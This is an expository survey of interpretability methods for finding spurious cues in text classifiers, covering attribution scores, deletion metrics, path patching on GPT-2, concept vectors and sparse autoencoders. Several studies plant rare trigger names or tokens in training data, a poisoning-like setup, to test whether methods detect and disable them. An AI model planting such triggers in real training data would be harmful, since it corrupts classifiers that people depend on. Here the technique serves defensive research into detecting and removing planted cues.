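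Some shortcuts don't consist of particular words. If a classifier treats high word overlap between two sentences as a sign of entailment, the scores would still produce a list of highlighted words, but a reader could hardly work out the rule from it. BERT's base version, with 110 million parameters, is also tiny by present standards.

A ranking has a top word even when the classifier has no cue to rely on. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. In one dataset, the sequences consisted only of commas and full stops. The networks performed at chance level, so no position should have stood out consistently. The researchers recorded where each method's top token fell and measured how far the distribution was from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the comma data, the plain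 gradient's distance was 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. LIME's distance was 0.23 on BERT and 0.07 on ModernBERT.

The networks may cause part of this, since their outputs can be arbitrarily sensitive to some positions even when they have learned nothing useful. But results differed widely between methods applied to the same networks, so the choice of method must also cause some of it. This is compatible with the gradient's success on planted cues, because a gradient ranking can find a strong cue when there is one and still put the first token on top when there isn't. A developer therefore needs to check that the top word isn't ranked first by default.

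### A toxicity classifier with no known answer

Disagreements between methods are harder to resolve on a real filter, where nobody has planted the cue. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa on 20,000 of the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, and compared SHAP with integrated gradients. The classifier was 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments, but a filter that flagged nothing would have reached 92%. The classifier correctly flagged 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

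SHAP concentrated its scores on a few conspicuous words, such as insults. In some false positives, it gave a high score to a swear word or political term that was harmless in context. One false positive was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". False negatives tended to be indirect or rhetorical, and their scores were weak and scattered, with no word clearly driving the prediction.

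Integrated gradients spread the scores over more of the text. In a comment that the classifier correctly labelled non-toxic with a probability of 0.997, the highest-scoring tokens were "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165), and a fragment of a web address also scored highly. Dhara and Sheth interpret this spread as sensitivity to context, though it makes the explanation less readable.

The study doesn't establish that interpretation, because it compares selected examples and the researchers deliberately used no measure of faithfulness. A high score for "to" could mean that the classifier used the surrounding phrase, or it could be noise from a poorly chosen baseline, which Bastings and colleagues found to be a serious problem on BERT. The SHAP result plausibly suggests that the filter gives too much weight to particular words, but confirming this would require counterfactual edits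 of the highlighted words.

### Scoring explanations by deletion

Researchers who want a number without planting a cue usually delete words. Let *r* be the words that a method ranks highest and $p(x)$ the predicted probability of the label for the text *x*. The two standard scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and *r* alone is the text with everything else removed. Suppose a filter gives a comment a toxicity probability of 0.90. If deleting the top word lowers it to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If the top word by itself gets 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

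The main objection to deletion is that it produces texts unlike any the classifier saw in training. Deleting "hate" from "I hate all Muslims", for example, leaves "I all Muslims". If the probability then changes, the classifier may have relied on "hate", or it may respond unpredictably to broken sentences. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 for images with altered pixels. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between the effects of unnatural inputs, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical requirements instead.

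LIME and SHAP have the same weakness because they compute their scores from altered texts. LIME usually worked better when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token than with the mask token, which fits this explanation, since BERT encounters only the former during fine-tuning on the task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model's training prepared it to handle. Most existing classifiers would need extra training on incomplete texts before their attributions could meet that condition.

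Kamp and colleagues also found that deletion scores could not detect the plain gradient's preference for certain positions. On sequences of punctuation marks with random labels, both scores were close to zero for every method, because deleting tokens hardly affected a classifier that had learned nothing. Near-zero scores are correct for such a classifier, and the researchers suggest using them as a check that a network has not picked up an artefact in the data, but they do not show which explanation is better.

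### Tests on large language models

A large language model can act as a classifier if the prompt asks for a label and the researcher reads the probability of the label word. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B used this way. The datasets included SST-2, IMDb and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

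Huang and Chan began with Zhao and Shan's softer alternative to deletion, which sets word vectors to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores, and measures how much the distribution over the next word changes. The measure has two versions, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and higher is better for both. Huang and Chan found that a method with high average scores retains more words in the sufficiency test, regardless of how well it ranks them, which makes the measure flawed. On IMDb reviews with Llama, purely random scores retained 80 words on average, compared with 18 to 21 for the gradient methods, and got a better sufficiency result (0.132) than integrated gradients (0.089).

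To correct this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target. For instance, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5, and squaring them lowers the average to 0.36 without changing their order. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

After the correction, the four standard gradient methods (including gradient times input and integrated gradients) beat random scores on sufficiency for all three classification datasets and both models. On SST-2, however, all four did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness. They got between 0.374 and 0.435 in one model, where random scores got 0.466, and between 0.290 and 0.306 in the other, where random scores got 0.312. Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness in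 both models, but on SST-2 it scored below random in one of them.

Keeping the highlighted words preserved the classifier's answer better than keeping random ones, but removing them from these short sentences did no more damage than removing random ones. The gradient methods may rank words badly, or the sentences may contain enough other signs of sentiment for the classifier to judge them without the highlighted words. Random gaps may also make the input more confusing. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered vectors may still differ from those of natural text. Because they planted no cue, their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

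Agreement between methods also does not show which of them is right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input on 32,768 features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it processed film-review sentences. They then switched features off or strengthened them and measured the effect on the model's output. Scores calculated for each sentence predicted which way a feature would push the output better than averaged scores did. Their apparent advantage in ranking features by importance came from registering which features were active in the sentence, not from ranking causal effects more accurately.

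## Tracing a cue through attention heads, concepts and learned features

Attribution scores rank the words of a text but don't show what the network does with them. To study that, researchers can replace or switch off one part of the network at a time and measure how the output changes. If only a few parts carry a shortcut, a developer could use those parts to find the cue and then disable them.

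### Actor names planted in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens traced a cue they had planted themselves. They cut IMDb film reviews down to two sentences each and used a name tagger to find the actors, so that they could replace any actor with another of the same gender. They then inserted one actor's name (the "good" name) into a few positive training reviews and another's (the "bad" name) into a few negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily, and one pair was Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage.

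The classifier was GPT-2. Its prompt contained the review and two options, "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and its prediction was the letter with the higher logit at the last token. The table shows percentage accuracy on test reviews, averaged over four networks trained with different pairs of names.

| Reviews | Original name | Good name | Bad name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
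| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

When the name contradicted the label, accuracy fell by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones, an average of 33 points. Eshuijs and colleagues report that the cue appeared in only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3%. At one point they give the frequency as 0.03%, but this appears to be a slip.

At a frequency of 1%, the networks misclassified nearly every review in which the name contradicted the label. At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, the outcome depended on the pair of names. The good name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 16 and 15 points in two of the networks, but by less than one point in the other two. The planted correlation was equally strong in all four, so one could not have predicted which networks would rely on it by counting names in the training data. Also at 0.1%, a name that matched the label in only 80%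 of its reviews still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

### Locating the parts that carry the cue

Each attention head and each feed-forward layer (the layers between the attention layers, which process every token separately) adds its output to a token's running vector. The final vector is therefore a sum of all these outputs. The logit for a letter is the dot product of the final vector with that letter's output vector, $u_A$ or $u_B$. Leaving normalisation aside, one can calculate how much any single part's output *z* contributes to the lead of "A" over "B". This is the logit difference:

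$$LD(z) = z \cdot (u_A - u_B)$$

Suppose $u_A - u_B$ is (2, −1). A head that outputs (1.5, 0.5) adds 2.5 to the lead of "A", the negative label, over "B". A feed-forward layer that outputs (0.2, 0.4) adds nothing to that lead.

The logit difference covers only what a part contributes directly. It doesn't show whether the name caused that contribution, or which earlier parts prepared it. Path patching can show both, using three runs of the classifier:

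1. Run it on a review with the bad name and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name of the same gender and number of tokens, and store the output of every part.
3. Run the first version again, but replace one part's output with the stored one, and pass the replacement only to chosen later parts.

If the logit difference drops from 3.0 to 1.2 in the third run, the name's effect through that part and that route is 1.8.

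Eshuijs and colleagues ran this procedure on 200 positive reviews with the bad name. They first let each replacement reach only the output. One head in layer 11 had by far the largest effect, followed by two heads in layer 10, and no feed-forward layer had much effect. To find the parts of the model that acted through these three "label heads", they then passed replacements only to the heads' value vectors. This time the feed-forward layers stood out, especially the first.

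They propose that the early feed-forward layers add information associated with that actor to the vector at the name's position, and that the label heads then attend to the name and add a vector favouring one label to the last token. The main label head did attend more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed more strongly towards "negative".

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector at the name's position contains nothing about the words that follow. Any label information that a head takes from there can't depend on whether the later text praises the film.

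To check how much of the effect they had traced, the researchers ran reviews with a neutral name and inserted the bad name's stored outputs along this route only. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points on positive reviews and rose by 11.4 points on negative ones, compared with a fall of 19.5 and a rise of 16.6 when the reviews contained the bad name itself. The route therefore reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, and the rest must have travelled through other parts of the model.

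The important heads differed between trained networks but were always in the last few layers. When the cue was rarer, more parts of the network were involved, and the most important head hardly distinguished the planted name from a random one. Path patching gives the clearest results for strong cues, which are also the ones simpler methods are most likely to find.

### Head-based Token Attribution

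Path patching requires a suspected cue, because the researcher has to choose which word to replace. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which Eshuijs and colleagues developed from these findings, works back from the heads to the words.

A head's output at the last token *T* is the sum of the transformed value vectors $f(x_i)$, each multiplied by its attention weight $a_{Ti}$. The logit difference of a sum is the sum of the logit differences, so the head's contribution splits exactly into one term per token:

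$$LD\Bigl(\sum_i a_{Ti} f(x_i)\Bigr) = \sum_i a_{Ti}\, LD\bigl(f(x_i)\bigr)$$

HTA keeps the set *H* of heads whose total contribution, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold τ. It then adds up each token's terms over those heads:

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{h \in H} a^{(h)}_{Ti}\, LD\bigl(f^{(h)}(x_i)\bigr)$$

This score accounts for direction, unlike attention weights and vector length. Here is an invented example for the review "Spielberg was great.", in which positive numbers favour the negative label. The remaining attention goes to tokens that contribute nothing.

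| Token | Head 1: weight × LD | Head 2: weight × LD | HTA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.60 × 5.0 = 3.0 | 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.2 | 3.2 |
| great | 0.10 × −4.0 = −0.4 | 0.50 × −2.0 = −1.0 | −1.4 |
| full stop | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.20 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.7 | −0.8 | 1.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both heads count. The name pushes towards the negative label more than "great" pushes the other way.

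The researchers tested how well HTA, LIME and integrated gradients separated the bad name from random names, using 1,000 positive reviews, each with the bad name and then with a random one. HTA and LIME had about the same AUC. Integrated gradients had a lower AUC, though that method depends heavily on its baseline. HTA did better than LIME on Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Even if two methods both score every bad name above every random one, a threshold is easier to set for the method with the wider gap.

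HTA also needs far less compute. It takes one run of the classifier and no gradients, whereas LIME took 3,000 runs per review according to the main text, or 1,000 according to the appendix.

This test compares names only with other names, so a method could do well on it and still rank the planted name below many other words in the review. On reviews without planted names, HTA's highest-scoring tokens included "10" in the rating "4/10" and the last piece of "Tarantino". Both could be natural cues, but no one tested this by editing them.

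HTA scores the position that a head reads from, but by a late layer that position may hold information from many earlier words. A classifier that uses the whole review may form its prediction at the final full stop. HTA would then give the full stop a high score, wrongly suggesting that punctuation is the cue. Eshuijs and colleagues also note that later layers might cancel a head's contribution, and that they tested only actor names in a left-to-right model.

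### Switching off the heads

In one network, switching off the label heads reduced the average drop caused by contradictory names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the heads seem to have contributed little besides the shortcut.

The average combines very different results for the two names. After the change, the bad name lowered the score on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the good name still lowered the score on negative reviews by 11.3 points, compared with about 41 before. Perhaps the heads matched the bad name better because the researchers had used that name to trace them. Other heads can also take over when some are switched off, so a developer would need to repeat the swap test afterwards.

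### Directions that stand for a concept

A classifier can also rely on cues that aren't tied to particular words, such as tone or sentiment. Concept-based methods represent a concept as a direction in the network's vector space and measure how the output changes when a text's vector moves in that direction.

In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) used this approach to examine how a toxicity classifier combines sentiment with identity terms. The classifier was a RoBERTa network trained on the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, with an added training objective to reduce unintended bias. For each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, they put 100 adjectives into the sentence "They are ___". They averaged the CLS vectors of a random 50 of these sentences to get a concept vector *v*, and repeated this 100 times.

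Let $r_x$ be the CLS vector of a text *x*, and *h* the function that turns this vector into the logit for a label. The sensitivity of the label to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(r_x) \cdot v$$

A positive *S* means that a tiny step towards the concept raises the logit. The concept's TCAV score is the share of 1,000 random tweets for which *S* is positive.

The average score for the toxicity label was 0.87 for very negative sentiment, 0.47 for negative sentiment and 0 for the other three levels, which is roughly right for a toxicity filter. But the pattern changed when the researchers replaced "They" with the name of a group. Even when the adjectives were neutral, the toxicity and insult labels were highly sensitive to sentences about every group tested except women and disabled people.

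The classifier's sensitivity to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims stayed high even with very positive adjectives, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a text would tend to raise its toxicity score. Sentences about disabled people had the opposite problem, because the classifier was insensitive even to very negative adjectives. Sentences about objects ("These things are ___") had no effect at any level of sentiment, so the sentence pattern wasn't responsible for these results.

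This is good evidence of reliance on identity terms, although it comes from one sentence pattern and one classifier. The score measures how often the logit rises, not by how much, so many tiny increases can produce a high score. A low score can also hide a real effect. When Nejadgholi and colleagues pooled very negative and very positive sentences into one concept, it scored 0.01 for toxicity, but adding those sentences to tweets raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.11 on average, nearly as much as the negative sentences did (0.12). They count the low score in the method's favour because the pooled sentences don't form a coherent concept, but it also means that someone auditing a filter can't use a low score to rule out reliance.

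### When the direction itself rests on a spurious cue

Researchers often obtain a concept direction by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate examples of the concept from other examples. The probe can learn a shortcut too. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes* with 148 visual concepts, such as "horse", in an image-recognition network. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected images that lacked the concept but that the probe had accepted, and trained a second probe to accept those images.

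The second probe was trained without any examples of the concept, but it still detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), whereas the directions for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Much of the ordinary probe's success therefore seems to come from things that accompany the concept, such as the surroundings in which horses usually appear.

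The experiment used images and few training examples, so the figures may not carry over to text, but the same risk exists there. A developer who trains a probe for "anger" on posts about Muslims might get a direction that partly represents Muslims. Nejadgholi and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging short sentences that differed only in the adjective, instead of training a probe on collected texts.

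Another objection is that a concept may not correspond to a straight direction at all. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, represented concepts such as "obscene" with a second neural network *g* and compared its gradient with that of the toxicity classifier *f*:

$$\text{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert^2}$$

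For harmless comments that the classifier got wrong, this gave "obscene" a score of −0.030, while the linear method gave +0.016. Garg and colleagues consider the negative sign more intuitive, because obscenity should count against a non-toxic label. That argument rests on plausibility, and the classifier may well have used obscenity in a counterintuitive way, since it misclassified these comments. Without a planted cue, the correct sign is unknown.

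### Features that the network's vectors are made of

With concept methods, a person has to think of the concept first. Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of features without labels, and people interpret them afterwards. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, write the reconstruction of a network's vector *a* as

$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i f_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

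Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $c_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, and σ is a function that sets many of the activations to zero. There are more features than numbers in the vector, but training rewards reconstructing the vector accurately from only a few features at a time. Ideally, the vector for "Canada" would break down into features for countries, North America and words that start with C. A person or a language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it.

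*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) examined the learned features of a classifier that had come to rely on gender. The classifier was trained on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could learn to distinguish either profession or gender. The researchers inspected the features that influenced the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched them off. This removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender and worked as well as choosing the features with the help of the gender labels.

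Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure as a test called Spurious Correlation Removal. They trained a linear classifier on male professors and female nurses, and ranked the autoencoder's features by their effect on a second classifier trained to predict gender. The ranking score was

$$I_i = (f_i \cdot P)\,(\bar{c}_i^{\,+} - \bar{c}_i^{\,-})$$

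where *P* contains the gender classifier's weights and the bracket is the difference in the feature's average activation between the two genders. They switched off the highest-ranked features and measured accuracy on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses. The final score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

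$A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the balanced classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

This version uses the gender labels to select features, so it tests whether an autoencoder keeps gender separate from profession, not whether anyone would have discovered the cue. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version closer to the original, in which a language model judged which features were relevant. The model's agreement with human judgements was moderate (0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

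### How well the removal works

*SAEBench* (2025) included the test in a wider benchmark, and later results vary widely. Gadgil and colleagues switched off 20 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and compared one large autoencoder with ensembles of eight smaller ones.

| Professions | One large autoencoder | Eight, trained independently | Eight, each trained on what the others missed |
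|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Even the best result was less than 7% of the possible improvement. *Sparse Feature Circuits* probably did much better because it used autoencoders at many points in the network and switched off more features. The independently trained autoencoders may have done worst because they learned many similar gender features, so switching off 20 left others in place.

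Better training helps somewhat. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the direction used to detect each feature to match more closely the direction used to reconstruct it. This improved removal at every sparsity level in Pythia-160M. In the larger Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was slightly better when few features were active, and the new method was better otherwise. With ordinary training, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point can learn quite different features, so a developer might find a gender feature in one but not the other. The constraint reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

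*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised for rare concepts raised accuracy on the worst-served group, such as male nurses, by 12.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ranks features by their estimated effect on the label, but people still have to pick out the ones related to gender. All of these studies use the same biographies, in which pronouns and first names reveal gender. A less recognisable cue would be a harder test.

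### Correlated features can end up in one

A feature helps find a spurious cue only if it separates the cue from whatever occurs with it. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that autoencoders mix correlated features when the limit on active features is too low.

For example, suppose "nurse" and "female" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and 80% of texts about nurses are about women. If the autoencoder can use only one feature for each text, a pure "nurse" feature leaves a squared error of 1 whenever "female" is present, or 0.80 on average. A feature made of "nurse" plus 0.8 times "female" leaves a squared error of 0.04 in those texts and 0.64 in the others, or 0.16 on average. Training favours the mixed feature because its average error is lower.

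Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed the effect on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder limited to 11 active features recovered all 50. One limited to 5 learned mixtures of features, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 when they gave it the correct features under the same limit. A developer who chose between autoencoders by reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct one. Such an autoencoder also mixes features that tend not to occur together, with a negative sign. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have too low a limit.

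If a classifier relies on gender, switching off a "nurse" feature that mixes gender and profession would remove some of the evidence for the profession along with the cue. The feature's label might not mention gender. If every doctor in the autoencoder's training texts is a man, a feature that responds to doctors looks the same as one that responds to men, as Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026). An intervention based on such a feature may fail on texts where the correlation doesn't hold.

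### Comparison with simpler classifiers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned features help with classification in general. Using 113 datasets, they trained some probes on the internal vectors of Gemma-2-9B and others on the autoencoder features computed from those vectors. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best method, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus the autoencoder probes. Adding the autoencoder probes slightly lowered average test performance. It also brought no average gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

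Spurious features explained only a small part of that last failure. In two tasks, dropping the features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen on the new texts. Features that looked relevant could fail too. One that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

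The autoencoder exposed a real cue in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One feature separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, yet it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last characters and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The full stop was a genuine spurious cue here, although it would be a false lead in an HTA explanation. The two cases would look much alike in a list of highlighted tokens, but changing the final character and rerunning the classifier would distinguish them.

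Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that an ordinary probe could have led to the same discovery. When they ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The autoencoder is still more practical because there are public collections of labelled features, and one text can be checked against thousands of them. But some of the labels are wrong. A feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.989) was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone using labels to remove irrelevant features would have discarded it.

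Learned features can also help audit training data before anyone trains a classifier. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,000 labelled features were active in each. They looked for pairs of features that often occurred together but had unrelated labels. To test this method, they hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and it found the correlations. A language model that read the same texts found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

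Jiang and colleagues found, in 5,000 of the forum comments used to train toxicity filters, that features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. They found this without needing a list of identity terms.

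## Whether explanations reveal cues nobody suspected

In the tests on planted tokens and actor names, the researchers knew which word to look for, but a developer with a new classifier usually doesn't.

Checking a suspected cue is easier than discovering an unsuspected one. A developer who suspects "Spielberg" can collect reviews that contain the name, look at its attribution scores and swap it for another name. To discover an unsuspected cue, the developer has to come across a text that contains it, the explanation has to highlight it, and the developer has to realise that the highlighted word shouldn't matter. Bastings and colleagues tested only whether the explanation highlights the cue. Every test text contained the planted tokens, and a program that had been given those tokens checked the ranking. A precision of 0.99 in that test therefore doesn't show how often a person would discover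 the cue.

Rare cues are easy to miss. The actor names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted greatly harmed the classifier, yet appeared in only about 0.3% of training reviews. If a cue is equally rare in the reviews a developer inspects, a random sample of 100 has only about a one-in-four chance of including it. The developer would need to inspect about 1,000 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

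### An experiment on images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would alert someone to a spurious cue they did not already know about. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

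They confirmed that the networks relied on the cue with a spurious score. For a cue *c* planted in class *j*, this is the probability that adding *c* to an image moves it into class *j*, given that the network had put it in another class:

$$SC = P\bigl(\hat{y}(x + c) = j \mid \hat{y}(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the network's score is 0.90. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

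The experiment covered three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods highlighted pixels, concept scores measured sensitivity to features that a person had specified, and influence functions ranked the training images by their effect on a prediction. For the attribution methods, the researchers compared heat maps with a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high:

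- Known-cue detection compares a spurious network's heat map, on an image with the cue, with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. It should be high.
- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal networks' heat maps on images without the cue. If it is high, someone who never sees the cue gets no warning.
- False alarm compares the two networks' heat maps on images with the cue. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map. Both should be low, because the normal network ignores the cue.

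These are the results for the hand X-rays, with the tag before the slash and the blur after it.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
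| False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 / – | 0.53 / – | 0.46 / – | 0.61 / – |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but none picked out the blur. They also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71), so a highlighted tag was no evidence that a network relied on it.

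The cause-for-concern figures support the researchers' pessimism less clearly. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag across the datasets, roughly weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the heat maps did differ even without the tag. But a developer usually has only one network and no clean copy to compare it with, and a different-looking heat map doesn't show what is wrong.

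Concept scores detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. An automatic method that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested, and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

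Influence functions could even be falsely reassuring. People sometimes judge them by the proportion of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class, and this proportion rose when the network relied on a spurious cue.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

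| Explanation shown | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been told about possible cues and saw concept scores rejected the spurious classifier. Among those who had not been told, SmoothGrad and concept scores lowered the spurious classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal classifier's at 4. The drop indicates doubt about the classifier but doesn't show that participants detected the cue, and medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure.

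### What carries over to text

The similarity figures don't carry over to text, since they depend on how heat maps of images look, but the problem of invisible cues does. Highlighting can mark a tag or a name but not a blur, and word scores have the same difficulty with a text's length or its overlap with another sentence. False alarms also carry over, at least in part, since Kamp and colleagues found that gradient scores favoured certain positions in networks that had learned nothing.

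Because words recur, a developer can average a word's score over thousands of texts and rank the whole vocabulary, which isn't possible with pixels. Chew and colleagues' ranking put "Canada" at the top for toxicity data, and nobody had to suspect it beforehand. But a spurious cue can be harder to recognize in text than in an image, since an actor's name looks normal in a film review while a hospital tag looks out of place on an X-ray.

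### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They objected that the similarity measures have no clear zero point and use different units for different kinds of explanation. In one check, heat maps of pure noise got a cause-for-concern score of 0.996 and ideal heat maps got 0.991, so the measure could hardly distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

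Their alternative is to train a second classifier, the detector, to tell from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. Measured in bits, the detector's average loss is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS} + \text{the detector's own error}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The loss proved hard to estimate, so the researchers used the detector's accuracy as the score. At 0.5, the detector is guessing.

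For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The table shows accuracy on all images, then on images that did not contain the cue and did not belong to its class.

| Images and cue | Integrated gradients | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
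|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.799 / 0.590 | 0.887 / 0.860 | 0.715 / 0.578 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.831 / 0.689 | 0.881 / 0.829 | 0.707 / 0.596 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.717 / 0.610 | 0.795 / 0.707 | 0.744 / 0.652 |
| 3D shapes, square | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.675 / 0.615 | 0.595 / 0.562 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 0.996 / 0.997 | 0.867 / 0.844 | 0.720 / 0.636 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.703 / 0.645 | 0.569 / 0.566 |

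Every score is above 0.5, so explanations contain information about reliance on a cue even when the cue is absent. On the 3D shapes, the detector was almost never wrong about heat maps that, according to Cardozo and colleagues, would show a person no obvious sign of the problem.

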